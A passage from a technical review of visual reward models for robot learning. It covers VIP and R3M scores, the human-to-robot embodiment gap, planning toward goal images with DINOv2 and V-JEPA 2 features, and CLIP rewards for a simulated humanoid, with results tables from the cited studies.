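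When rewarded only for success, the agent solved no tasks, whether its input was VIP's embeddings or the simulator's true state. It therefore needed the dense reward, but the comparison between encoders still doesn't separate the quality of the input from the quality of the reward.

The simulator also has a hand-written dense reward, which combines the position errors of the object and the arm with bonuses for getting close. Ma and colleagues plotted VIP's reward against it for the steps the planner took in the easy version. The best match had an $R^2$ of 0.95, meaning that a straight line accounts for 95% of the variation. For 8 of the 12 tasks, at least one of the three cameras gave a high correlation. The correlation was strongest on runs that solved the task. VIP sometimes gave high rewards where the hand-written reward was low. R3M did this much more often, but each encoder's plot used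 runs guided by its own score, so the two plots cover different states.

### Twenty demonstrations on a real robot

For the real robot, Ma and colleagues used the score in reward-weighted regression, which is behaviour cloning with a weight on each recorded step. Steps that bring the camera image closer to the goal get more weight. The team recorded 20 demonstrations per task, except for the drawer, where they combined 10 demonstrations with 20 failed attempts. The goal embedding was the average over the last frames of all the demonstrations.

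The success rates below, in percent, come from ten trials each. "Weighted" means reward-weighted regression and "copied" means plain behaviour cloning.

| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, copied | R3M, weighted | R3M, copied | VIP trained only on the demonstrations, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 100 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Push bottle | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Place toy melon on plate | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
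| Fold towel | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten trials are few for any single task, but across all four tasks VIP's score raised the number of successes from 13 to 34 out of 40. This is better evidence than the offline experiment by Cui and colleagues, which compared two different learning methods. Here, the weighted method reduces to plain copying when every reward is zero, so the gain must come from the weights. R3M's score also helped with the drawer and the bottle, but not with the two tasks that involve grasping.

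The last column is for an encoder that Ma and colleagues trained from scratch with VIP's loss on the task's own demonstrations. The robot never succeeded with it, and the safety system had to stop the arm in nearly all trials. They attribute this to overfitting to the small dataset. Plain copying doesn't use the score, and it also never succeeded with this encoder. The embeddings were evidently unusable as input, so the experiment doesn't show whether their distances would have made a good reward.

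As in Cui and colleagues' offline test, the robot learned from recordings and never searched for high scores.

### Later tests of VIP and R3M

In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested the released versions of VIP, R3M and CLIP on five tasks in Meta-World, a simulator for tabletop manipulation. They used the models' scores as rewards in offline reinforcement learning. They also used the scores to label which of two recorded segments was better, and trained a reward network on 100 of these preference labels per task. R3M used its language network with a sentence as the goal, while VIP compared image embeddings with the embedding of a goal image.

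| Average over five tasks | VIP | R3M | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with scores as rewards (%) | 59.4 | 38.5 | 51.7 |
| Correlation with the true reward | 0.39 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Preference labels correct (%) | 66.8 | 85.0 | 57.4 |
| Success with preferences (%) | 51.9 | 60.4 | 53.6 |

VIP clearly beats R3M in the first row, as it did in the kitchen, but R3M matches or beats VIP in the other rows. The first row may also be the least informative about the scores. For closing a faucet, VIP's score had a correlation of 0.85 with the true reward and CLIP's had −0.30, yet the robot succeeded 41% of the time with VIP and 60% with CLIP. For closing a drawer, VIP's correlation was almost zero, yet the robot succeeded 70% of the time. Li and colleagues found that offline methods can succeed with wrong rewards, and something similar may have happened here. The correlations and label accuracies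 measure the scores more directly, and VIP does no better than R3M on them, at least when R3M can use its language network.

Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) compared the losses directly in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned copies of one recent encoder, SigLIP 2, with different losses on the same 132 Meta-World demonstrations, using sentences as goals. Then they showed each copy pairs of frames from random and imperfect attempts at three new tasks and checked which frame scored higher. The copy trained with the R3M-style loss ordered 66% of the pairs correctly, and those trained with VIP-style losses ordered between 52 and 58% correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The copy trained with a simple triplet loss, which only requires a later frame to match the sentence better than an earlier one, did best at 69%. Without fine-tuning, SigLIP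 2 ordered 47% correctly.

These numbers don't directly contradict the kitchen results, because Roy and colleagues replaced the goal image with a sentence, while VIP's loss was designed to count the steps between two frames of the same video. They also used far less data than the 4.3 million frames VIP was trained on. Their results do show that VIP's loss isn't better under all conditions.

In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues, one of whom co-authored VIP, retrained VIP on 100 demonstrations for each of ten Meta-World tasks, still using goal images. VIP's distances were less smooth on new demonstrations than on the training ones, and they did not clearly separate successful attempts from failed ones. In one failed attempt to open a window, the robot made the opening movement in mid-air without touching the handle, but VIP's estimate of progress still rose. The researchers suspect that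 relying on a goal image is the cause, because an embedding becomes less informative when the current scene is far from the goal. Their own method predicts how far apart in time two frames are, without a goal image, and gave better reinforcement learning results than VIP on all ten tasks.

Roy and colleagues trained new encoders on small robot datasets, as did Liu, Wen and colleagues, so only *VLP* tested the released VIP. None of the three repeated the experiment with larger planning budgets, so the finding that VIP improved while R3M and ResNet50 often got worse still comes only from the original paper.

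*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) also proposes a reward based on distance to a goal. The encoder comes from the robot's own control policy, and the goal is a set of embeddings from successful attempts. The score depends on the distance to the nearest few of them. The first planned experiment would score only the end of each attempt, possibly taking the lowest score over a short period afterwards, so that a brief resemblance to success receives a low score.

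## Encoders trained on human video, used to score robots

VIP and R3M learned from videos of people, but in the kitchen simulator they scored a robot arm. Researchers train on human video because there is much more of it than robot video. Something-Something V2 alone has 220,847 clips of people handling objects. A robot demonstration needs a robot and usually someone to operate it, and the teams in the real-robot experiments described below recorded 10 to 40 per task.

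Researchers call the difference between the human hands in the training videos and the robot being scored the embodiment gap.

### What changes from a person to a robot

Robot video differs from the human video used to train these encoders. It shows a gripper instead of a hand, and the camera is often on a fixed mount, whereas Ego4D's cameras move with the person wearing them. The movements also differ, because they depend on the hand or tool being used. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) filmed people using nine different hands and tools to move five pens into one cup and then into another. A bare hand could take all the pens at once and needed 11 seconds on average, while tweezers could take only one pen at a time and needed 28.

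*Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 63,830 pairs of videos in which a person and a robot do the same task. The robot took longer in 90% of the pairs, and its median time was 2.12 times the person's. On average, the action started 32% of the way through a human video and 3% of the way through a robot video.

Slowness alone doesn't spoil a goal score. If the robot passes through the same states at half the speed, their order by distance to the goal stays the same. But the score can fail in three other ways:

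- The encoder may not register the robot. If its training gave it no reason to represent grippers, it may produce nearly the same embedding wherever the gripper is.
- It may treat the arm's appearance as distance from the goal.
- It may have learned stages of the task that the robot doesn't pass through. If people always scoop up all five pens, the training videos never show one pen in the cup and four on the table, and the score for that state may be arbitrary.

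A robot gripper's appearance can interfere with the score, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the goal picture shows a human hand next to a closed drawer. The open drawer contributes 3 to the distance, and the gripper's unfamiliar appearance contributes 10 in a direction at right angles to it. The total distance is $\sqrt{3^2+10^2} = 10.44$, and closing the drawer reduces it only to 10. Turning the gripper so that its appearance contributes 9 instead of 10 reduces the total to 9.49, even though the drawer is still open.

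### Rewards learned by watching people

In *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (2022), Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained networks on Something-Something V2, with no robot data, and used them to reward simulated robot arms. One version predicts how many frames separate the current image from the goal image. The other learns embeddings with a time-contrastive loss and uses the distance between the embeddings of the two images. The goal images came from the robot's own camera.

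They added the score to a sparse reward of 1 for success. The robot needed 10 times as much practice to learn to push a puck with the sparse reward alone as with the time-contrastive score added, and more than 18 times as much to learn to open a drawer. For the drawer, they also had to supply an intermediate goal image of the gripper in the handle. Distances in R3M's embedding helped less on both tasks, although R3M had trained on about 17 times as much video. Even the pixel-by-pixel distance to the goal image helped the robot learn to push the puck faster, so a speed-up on that task doesn't require a very good score.

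Removing the sparse reward tests the score more directly. The robot could still learn to close a drawer, but in the pushing task it quickly learned to put its arm where the goal image showed it and ignored the puck. The encoder clearly registered the robot, and the arm looked the same in both images, so the failure must have another cause. Alakuijala and colleagues suggest that the distance relies too much on the arm because the arm's position predicts elapsed time well. They cite an earlier study that found the same problem in distances learned from robot data, so it can arise without human video.

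Tests on human video were also a poor predictor of which network would work better on a robot. Each version was tested with two architectures, and in both cases the robot learned less well from the one that ordered the frames of unseen human videos better. The rank correlations with the true order were 0.71 and 0.67 for the frame-counting version, and 0.66 and 0.62 for the time-contrastive one.

### VIP as the reward on a real arm

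In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) used VIP's score to train a real robot arm. They started with a policy trained on 10 demonstrations, then let the robot practise for 100 attempts, which took an hour or more. For comparison, they built a reward that also comes from human video but ignores the arm. Its network predicts how points on the relevant object will move next, and the robot gets a reward when the points move in the predicted direction.

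| Task | Success before practice (%) | After practice with VIP (%) | After practice with motion prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45 | 23 | 77 |
| Fold cloth | 45 | 8 | 73 |
| Wipe counter | 40 | 22 | 57 |

With VIP, the robot ended up worse than it started on all three tasks. Each average covers only three runs, and results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points for the microwave task with VIP. But the robot improved with the motion-prediction reward under the same learning algorithm, so the algorithm alone can't explain the decline. The comparison favours motion prediction in one respect, because Verghese and Atkeson trained that network separately for each task, while VIP is meant to work for any task.

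In one cloth-folding run, the robot skipped picking up the first corner, moved its gripper to the gripper's position in the goal image, and stopped. In a failed attempt at the microwave, the gripper missed the handle and pulled back, and VIP still gave the attempt some reward.

Verghese and Atkeson attribute these errors partly to the change from human to robot video. But their own reward worked despite the same change, and the goal image for the cloth showed the same robot. Liu, Wen and colleagues also found that VIP rewarded an opening movement in mid-air after they had retrained it on robot demonstrations. Giving too much weight to the arm in the image would explain these errors even if there were no embodiment gap.

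### One task, several bodies

Zakka and colleagues designed XIRL for demonstrators who do the same task in different ways. It trains an encoder by matching frames between videos, without labels for the stages of the task. For frame 10 of one video, XIRL finds the frames in a second video with the most similar embeddings and averages those embeddings, weighted by similarity. It then matches that average back to the first video. If the average position of the match is frame 14, the loss is $(14-10)^2 = 16$. A low loss means that frames showing the same stage have similar embeddings, even if one demonstrator is slower.

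The goal embedding is the average embedding of the last frames of all the demonstrations, and the reward is the negative squared distance between the current frame's embedding and the goal embedding. Zakka and colleagues tested this in a simple two-dimensional simulator where an agent sweeps three blocks into a zone. The agent could be a long, medium or short stick, or a gripper. The long stick could sweep all the blocks at once and took 48 steps on average, while the gripper took 111.

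They trained the encoder on 1,000 demonstrations from each of three bodies and used it to compute rewards for the fourth. The new body learned faster than with the other learned rewards they tried, and at least as fast as with the simulator's reward, which is the fraction of blocks in the zone. So an encoder can learn a measure of progress that carries over to a body that moves differently, at least when the camera and scene stay the same.

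In another experiment, XIRL trained the encoder only on real videos of people pushing an object, then used it to teach a simulated robot arm. The arm learned faster than with a sparse reward. But people had recorded the videos to resemble the robot's task, and the policy received the object's coordinates directly. XIRL also needs a new encoder for each task, so it isn't zero-shot the way VIP is.

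### Matching human and robot videos

If the goal image comes from a human video, human and robot frames of the same stage need similar embeddings. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 100 frames from human videos. For each frame, they found the robot frame with the most similar embedding and checked whether it showed the same stage, such as approaching, lifting or releasing. They ran the test on video pairs from the public dataset RH20T and again on their own videos.

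| Encoder | Correct on RH20T (of 100) | Correct on their own videos (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| R3M, frozen | 14 | 36 |
| R3M adapted with HR-Align | 22 | 43 |
| R3M adapted with Zhang and colleagues' method | 43 | 61 |

Zhang and colleagues don't report a chance level, but the stage boundaries they publish for RH20T suggest that a randomly chosen robot frame would be right about 10 to 25% of the time, depending on how they sampled the human frames. Frozen R3M is therefore hardly better than guessing there. A frozen encoder trained only on still images got 15 and 42 right, so learning from the order of frames in human video gave R3M no advantage here.

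Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced HR-Align in *Mitigating the Human-Robot Domain Discrepancy in Visual Pre-training for Robotic Manipulation*. They used 56,000 pairs of human and robot videos from RH20T. The encoder stays frozen for human videos, and a small added module changes its output for robot videos. Contrastive training matches each robot video's embedding with that of the paired human video.

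This matches whole videos, so it doesn't identify which frames correspond. Zhang and colleagues match individual frames instead. They favour matches between frames that look similar and occur at roughly the same relative time, and penalise matches that go backward as the human video advances.

Matching whole videos is easier. *HARP-VLA* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used an unadapted encoder to match each human video to its paired robot video. The match was correct 44% of the time. The reported percentages suggest there were 93 candidates, so guessing would be correct about 1% of the time. The encoder evidently captures something the two videos share, though this could be the objects or the background rather than the robot's movements. The paper's alignment method raised average accuracy across human-to-robot and robot-to-human matching from 44% to 79%.

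### Better policies are not the same as better scores

Most research on closing the embodiment gap uses the encoder only to provide input to a policy. HR-Align raised R3M's average success rate on 18 simulated tasks from 50% to 59%, although success rates fell on some tasks. *H2R* (2025) replaces the hands in first-person videos with robot arms before training the encoder, and reports higher success rates. According to *Robots Pre-train Robots* (2024), large robot datasets can be better than human datasets for training such encoders.

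A policy network learns which parts of the embedding to use, so it can ignore a large difference between humans and robots, especially if it only receives robot images. A plain distance counts every entry of the embedding in a fixed way, so it cannot learn to ignore that difference.

In practice, better video matching and higher policy success do not always go together. Zhu and colleagues found that HR-Align raised policy success from 37.6 to 39.7% without bringing paired human and robot videos any closer together. When they used HR-Align's loss in their own training method, the encoder matched videos better than the unadapted one (53% against 44%), but policy success fell to 35.1%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, HR-Align improved R3M's stage matching on RH20T from 14 to 22, while policy success on 23 new tasks stayed at about 12%.

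The best method in each of these two papers improved both measures, so the measures are at least somewhat related. But neither paper reports using the adapted encoder's distances as a reward, and Zhou and colleagues don't report doing so for HR-Align either.

Aligning humans and robots may not always be good for a policy. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) argues that if people and robots move very differently, a policy that maps the same object state to the same action for both will fail. A goal score doesn't have to output an action, so this objection doesn't apply to it directly. *Dream2Reward* (2026) trains a single reward model on both human and robot demonstrations, using a frozen encoder based on DINOv3.

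### When the goal image shows the same robot

The embodiment gap may matter less when the goal image shows the robot itself, because the same gripper appears in both images and most of the difference in appearance cancels. R3M matches human and robot frames poorly, but that need not be a problem when both images show the robot. VIP gave the smoothest distances on Ma and colleagues' robot videos without any training on robots. The networks that Alakuijala and colleagues trained on human video could also provide the only reward for training a robot to close a drawer.

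However, when the goal image shows the same robot, the score also depends on how closely the arm's pose matches the image, which caused the problems with the puck and the cloth. Leaving the arm out of the goal image, adding an intermediate goal image, or scoring only the object's movement could help.

One could measure how much of the remaining error comes from human video by training two encoders with the same loss, one on videos of people and one on videos of robots, and scoring the same robot with both. Zhou and colleagues did something similar by training R3M further on robot videos with its original loss. Average success on two simulated tasks with a robot hand rose from 74.0% to 77.7%, but here too the encoder was used only as input to the policy.

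## Planning toward a goal image with DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2 features

When Ma and colleagues planned with VIP and R3M, a simulator computed where each sequence of actions would lead. A robot in a real kitchen can't try 32 sequences and reset the room after each one, so it has to predict their outcomes. VIP and R3M also give each image a single embedding, which may contain little information about where things are. In DINO-WM, Zhou and colleagues instead trained a world model to predict the outcomes of actions as patch features, the embeddings that a frozen DINOv2 produces for each small square of an image.

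### How DINO-WM plans

DINOv2 divides a 196 × 196 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and produces 384 numbers per patch, or 75,264 for the whole image. The world model, a transformer with about 19 million parameters, takes the patch features of up to three recent frames, with the action attached to every patch, and predicts the patch features of the next frame. In most tasks, the next frame is five simulator steps later, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. Training minimises the squared error between the predicted features and the ones DINOv2 computes from the real frame.

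The training recordings contain no rewards. Zhou and colleagues used 2,000 episodes of random movement for a maze in which a ball has to reach a target. For Push-T, the task with the T-shaped block, they produced 18,500 episodes by replaying expert recordings with varying amounts of noise.

With $p$ for the world model, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, and $z_g$ for the patch features of the goal image, the predictions and the cost are

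$$\hat z_t = p(\hat z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad C = \|\hat z_T - z_g\|^2.$$

The first embedding, $\hat z_0$, comes from the current camera image. After that, the model works from its own predictions until the last step, $T$. The cost $C$ sums the squared differences over every number in every patch. The planner uses the cross-entropy method to search for the action sequence with the lowest $C$, carries out the first few actions, then takes a new picture and plans again.

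One plan took 53 seconds on a single graphics card, with 10 rounds of 100 sequences each. In a task called Wall, where the agent has to go through a door into the next room, the agent succeeded 96% of the time when it replanned and 74% when it carried out a whole plan blindly.

Walking to the door can take the agent farther from its goal at first. The cost depends only on where a plan ends, as it did for Ma and colleagues, so it doesn't penalise this detour if the plan is long enough to reach the other side of the door.

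### Patch features against single vectors

Zhou and colleagues also trained world models on three embeddings that use one vector per image, and planned with each: DINOv2's whole-image output, R3M and a ResNet trained on ImageNet. The first four columns below give success rates in percent over 50 start-goal pairs. The columns for Rope and Granular, in which a robot arm rearranges a rope or about a hundred loose particles, give an error score instead, where lower is better.

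| Encoder output | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T | Rope (error) | Granular (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patch features | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| DINOv2 single vector | 96 | 58 | 60 | 44 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| R3M | 94 | 34 | 40 | 42 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| ResNet | 98 | 12 | 6 | 20 | 1.08 | 0.90 |

All four types of features did well in the maze, and patch features worked best in every other environment. In Reach, a two-jointed arm has to match the pose in the goal image, and in Push-T both the block and the pusher have to end up in the right place. Zhou and colleagues suggest that representing an image as a single vector loses the spatial detail these tasks need.

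Chun, Jeong and Kim (2025), in *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning*, repeated the comparison using DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Planning with patch features succeeded in 75% of Push-T attempts, compared with 43% for the single vector. For the loose particles, the rates were 75% and 20%. The gap was smaller in Wall, where the rates were 92% and 85%, so the large gap that Zhou and colleagues found there may depend on implementation details.

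Chun and colleagues also planned with random subsets of the patches, redrawn at each planning step. With half the patches, success on Push-T was 70% and planning took less than half as long. With a tenth of them, success fell to 20%, lower than with the single vector. Neighbouring patches evidently repeat much of the same information, but the planner still needs enough of them to cover the scene.

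### Why one vector loses position

The simplest way to turn many patch features into one vector is to average them, as a ResNet does in its last step. Suppose an image has four squares in a row, and a square's feature is 1 if it contains a block and 0 if not. The goal is to move the block to square 4. The table gives the squared distance to the goal for each position of the block.

| Block in square | Average of the four features | Separate features | Separate features that also reflect neighbours |
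|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 (goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.25 wherever the block is, so its distance to the goal image's average is always zero. With real encoders, the average can still vary with the block's position. Features near the edge of an image differ from those in the middle, for example, and the maze results show that each vector alone contained enough information to locate a ball.

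DINOv2 learns its single vector instead of averaging, but training that vector to match across different crops of one photograph also removes some information about position, because a mug at the left edge of one crop may be in the centre of another. Training the patch features to fill in masked squares helps them keep position information, because the task depends on what is in each place.

Patch features also have a weakness, shown in the third column. If each feature described only its own square, moving the block from square 1 to square 3 would not reduce the distance. A planner could recognise the finished state but would get no guidance toward it. The last column adds 0.5 to the squares next to the block, which makes the distance fall with every move. In DINOv2, each patch's embedding draws on the rest of the image, and most objects cover several patches, so the real distance probably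 behaves more like the last column. It is hard to know how far from the goal this guidance extends without measuring it.

### Prediction and distance in one number

DINO-WM uses the encoder's features both as the state that the world model predicts and to compute the distance that the planner minimises. If a single vector barely records the angle of the T-shaped block, the world model can't predict how a push will turn the block, and the distance can't reflect whether the angle is right. Either problem could produce the 44% success rate on Push-T. The comparison therefore shows that patch features make a better planning system, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better distances. R3M and the ResNet also differ from DINOv2 in architecture and training data, so the fairest comparison is between DINOv2's patches and its own single vector.

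Planning success depends heavily on the prediction model. When Zhou and colleagues trained theirs on 200 Push-T episodes instead of 18,500, success fell from 92% to 8%, although the encoder and the cost formula stayed the same.

Some of the distances may also have been poor measures of progress toward the goal. Zhou and colleagues trained separate networks to turn predicted embeddings back into pictures and compared these with the real future frames. In Wall, the ResNet model's pictures were nearly as accurate as the patch model's, with errors of 0.002 and 0.0016, but the ResNet model succeeded 12% of the time and the patch model 96%. If the ResNet model predicted well, its distance to the goal was probably the problem. The evidence is weak, though, because a picture of a mostly empty room can score well even if a small dot is in the wrong place.

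A cleaner experiment would keep the patch-based world model and change only the cost, for example by averaging the predicted patches before measuring the distance. Alternatively, a simulator could compute the outcomes, as in the work of Ma and colleagues.

### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms

Researchers at Meta applied the same idea to real robots in *V-JEPA 2*. Their encoder has about a billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. They froze it and trained a 300-million-parameter world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The recordings include failed attempts, and the researchers used no task or success labels in training.

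V-JEPA 2-AC represents a camera image as a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers per square. The planner minimises

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \|P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g\|_1,$$

where $P$ is the world model's prediction after $T$ actions, $z_k$ is the embedding of the current image, and $s_k$ gives the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The subscript 1 stands for a sum of absolute differences, in which one entry that is off by 10 counts as much as ten entries that are off by 1. Squaring would make it count ten times as much.

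The team tested the system on arms in two labs that do not appear in Droid, with 10 trials per task in each lab. For comparison, they tested Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded actions, which they had fine-tuned on Droid and which also takes goal images. These are the average success rates in percent:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move gripper to a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp cup | 65 | 15 |
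| Grasp box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up box and place it | 65 | 10 |

The system had no training on these tasks and used a single ordinary camera, so the results are impressive for planning with a distance between embeddings. Most grasping errors are small. For example, the gripper has to put one finger inside the cup to grip the rim, and a slightly inaccurate action makes it miss.

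For pick-and-place, the robot received two intermediate goal images as well as the final one. It planned toward an image of the object in the gripper for 4 steps, an image of the object near its destination for 10, and the final image for 4. It switched goals on this schedule whether or not it had reached the intermediate goal. A person had therefore divided the task into stages, and the distance only had to guide the robot through each one.

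The robot succeeded in 65% of trials at picking up and placing the box, but in only 25% at grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp. Pick-and-place used more than one goal image, while grasping used only one. The extra images may have helped, or the two tests may have required different levels of grip precision. With 20 trials per task, chance could also explain part of the difference.

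The team plotted the cost the planner minimises for different single movements toward a goal 10 centimetres away. The cost varied smoothly and was lowest for a movement in the right direction but only about 5 centimetres long. Direction matters more than length when the planner replans after each action, and in the reaching tests the gripper got steadily closer to its target until it was within 4 centimetres.

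### Cameras and long plans

V-JEPA 2-AC must infer from the image which way a command such as "10 centimetres forward" will move the arm. This is ambiguous in many camera views because the robot's base is out of sight. The Meta team tried camera positions by hand until one worked for all their experiments, so the success rates apply to a favourable camera position. The ambiguity affects the predictions more than the distance measure, since the goal image comes from the same camera.

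Long plans are difficult because each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The reported comparison tests used single-action plans. Each decision took 16 seconds, during which the planner tried 800 sampled actions in each of 10 rounds.

A planner that looks one action ahead selects actions only by how much they immediately reduce the distance to the goal image. To fetch a cup and put it on a shelf, the gripper may first have to move away from its pose in the final image, which increases the distance. Using the intermediate images as goals avoids this problem because moving toward the cup then reduces the distance.

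Chun and colleagues shortened the search in another way, by using a trained policy to propose the candidates. On 50 tasks in the Meta-World simulator, the policy alone succeeded 42% of the time. When it proposed 10 sequences at each decision and the planner chose the one that ended nearest the goal image, success rose to 49%. Since a policy mostly proposes sensible actions, choosing among them by distance to the goal image is easier than choosing among random actions.

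### RoboJEPA: a larger predictor over a frozen encoder

If prediction limits these systems, a better world model should help even with the same encoder and distance. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with world models ranging from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. All predict the features of a frozen V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA 2, and plan by minimising the sum of absolute differences. The training data cover 12 kinds of robot and include 6,692 hours of recorded actions.

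They measured how far the predicted features were from the real ones over nine steps in unfamiliar scenes. The lowest error for a given amount of training computation, $C$, followed

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C}.$$

Here $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, and the other letters are fitted constants. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. It also showed that the largest models' errors were already close to $E$ for this dataset and training method. Training the models on longer sequences of their own predictions lowered $E$.

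In a simulated kitchen, the robot learned to move its gripper to a pose after around $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations of training, and to do so while holding an object after about three times that. Its ability to get around an obstacle began to improve sharply at around $10^{21}$ operations and levelled off near $10^{22}$. Larger models were not reliably better at this last task until Zholus and colleagues trained them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

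Pushing an object was the last ability to appear, at about $10^{22}$ operations. The robot's pose was the same at the start and in the goal image, so only the object's position differed. The planner therefore could not reduce the distance by matching the arm and ignoring the object, a shortcut that spoiled the puck-pushing experiment of Alakuijala and colleagues. Reaching for the object also increases the distance at first, so a planner must correctly predict the whole push to find that the distance ends up lower. But the test was lenient, because it counted any movement of the object toward its target as a success.

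On a real arm, Zholus and colleagues gave the robot only one image, of the final state. Success rates in percent were:

| Task | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 60 | 67 |
| Lift object | 30 | 50 |
| Pick and place | 21 | 27 |

These rates rose with the size of the world model, with the encoder and distance held fixed. So better predictions can improve behaviour without a change to the distance, at least with this amount of search. The pick-and-place rate is far below V-JEPA 2-AC's 65 to 80%, but V-JEPA 2-AC had intermediate images, and the robot setups and tests differed. Zholus and colleagues also tested $\pi_{0.5}$, a policy that follows written instructions. It reached 53% on pick-and-place but only 5% on grasping and 0% on lifting, perhaps because its robot training data rarely contained the word "lift".

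The study provides less evidence about the choice of encoder. Zholus and colleagues switched to V-JEPA 2.1 early on because world models built on V-JEPA 2 did not improve predictably with size. They did not vary the size of the encoder. They made the goal images by moving the robot through a set motion and placing the object in position by hand. Cui and colleagues had hoped to avoid this inconvenience by using internet photos and sketches.

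### When little of the frame moves

A distance that adds up differences over the whole image gives more weight to things that cover more of it. Suppose an image has 256 squares, of which the arm covers 40 and a small object covers 3, and each wrong square adds 1 to the distance. An object in the wrong place adds at most 6, for the 3 squares it should have left and the 3 it should now fill. An arm in the wrong place adds up to 80. A plan that moves the arm to its goal position without touching the object can therefore have a smaller distance than one that moves the object to its goal position but leaves the arm elsewhere.

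*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIM, a benchmark for studying scenes where little of the image changes. A small disc has to reach a coloured zone or push one of several small objects into it. Random actions change 0.37% of the image per prediction step, compared with 0.64% in Push-T, and the objects hardly move because the disc rarely hits them.

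The main experiments used LeWM, a world model whose encoder is trained on recordings of the task, so it isn't a frozen general-purpose encoder. LeWM solved 98% of Push-T trials but only 3 of 1,200 in SLIM. Its encoder had learned to ignore the disc and the objects, because leaving them out barely hurt its predictions. As a result, the distance to the goal was almost the same for every action sequence, and the planner had no basis for choosing among them. Adding a training loss that requires the agent's action to be recoverable from the embeddings raised success to 35%.

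A frozen encoder can't unlearn the disc in this way, but success with a frozen DINOv2 was only 4.8%, less than the 8% that an agent gets by always moving in one well-chosen direction. The added loss raised success to 16.3%. That loss could change only a small trained layer that shrank DINOv2's output from 384 numbers to 192, and this layer may have discarded information that DINOv2 had kept. The setup apparently used one vector per image, so patch features might do better.

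Intermediate images also helped in SLIM, whose encoder was again trained on the task. When Strohm and colleagues replaced the final goal image with images of three stages of the push, success rose from 27% to 62% on medium tasks and from 16% to 55% on hard ones.

Changes in appearance can also distort the score, because the distance includes differences irrelevant to the task. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) reimplemented DINO-WM and confirmed its high success rate on Push-T, at 92%. In a separate robustness test, it succeeded only 20% of the time before they changed anything, perhaps because the starts and goals were harder. Recolouring the pusher or the block lowered the success rate to 18%, changing the background colour lowered it to 10%, and changing the pusher's size lowered it to 4%. Because the rate was already so low, the test can't show how much such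 changes would hurt a system that was working well. It also can't show whether the changes harmed the predictions or the distance, since both rely on the encoder's features and an unfamiliar pusher can affect both.

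## CLIP as the only reward for a simulated humanoid

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC require an image of the finished state. A sentence takes less work to supply, but CLIP had done no better than chance with sentences in Cui and colleagues' kitchen tasks, and Adeniji and colleagues thought the scores were too noisy to maximise. Rocamonde and colleagues nevertheless trained a simulated humanoid to maximise them. In their main experiment, its only reward was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a camera frame and one sentence. It received no success signal or demonstrations.

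The humanoid is a standard test body in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its built-in reward covers only standing up, measured by the height of the robot's centre of mass. Kneeling and sitting in the lotus position would each need a new formula. Rocamonde and colleagues instead described each pose in words, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They trained each policy for 10 million steps, in 100-step episodes.

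A score that depends mostly on the robot's pose works well for the humanoid, which only has to reach a pose and hold it. The same kind of score rewards the wrong behavior when a robot arm has to push a puck or fold a cloth.

### Eight poses

| Pose | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100 |
| Lotus position | 100 |
| Standing up | 100 |
| Arms raised | 100 |
| Side splits | 100 |
| Hands on hips | 64 |
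| Arms crossed | 0 |
| Standing on one leg | 0 |

The team got these results with the plain cosine score and the first sentences they tried, although they had tuned the learning algorithm's settings on the kneeling pose. For the last three poses, they also tried other sentences and settings, without much improvement.

Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that standing on one leg is very hard or impossible in this simulator because the humanoid's feet are round. They also think CLIP models of the time could not distinguish hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing, because the postures look so similar. Benchmarks of fine visual distinctions can test for this weakness directly. In their project summary, *VLM-RM*, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) add that the robot could briefly stand on one leg or cross its arms but couldn't do either competently.

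Both explanations are conjectures. Training the robot with a hand-written reward for lifting one foot would show whether the simulator allows the pose. Comparing CLIP's scores for frames with crossed and hanging arms would show whether the score is the problem in that case.

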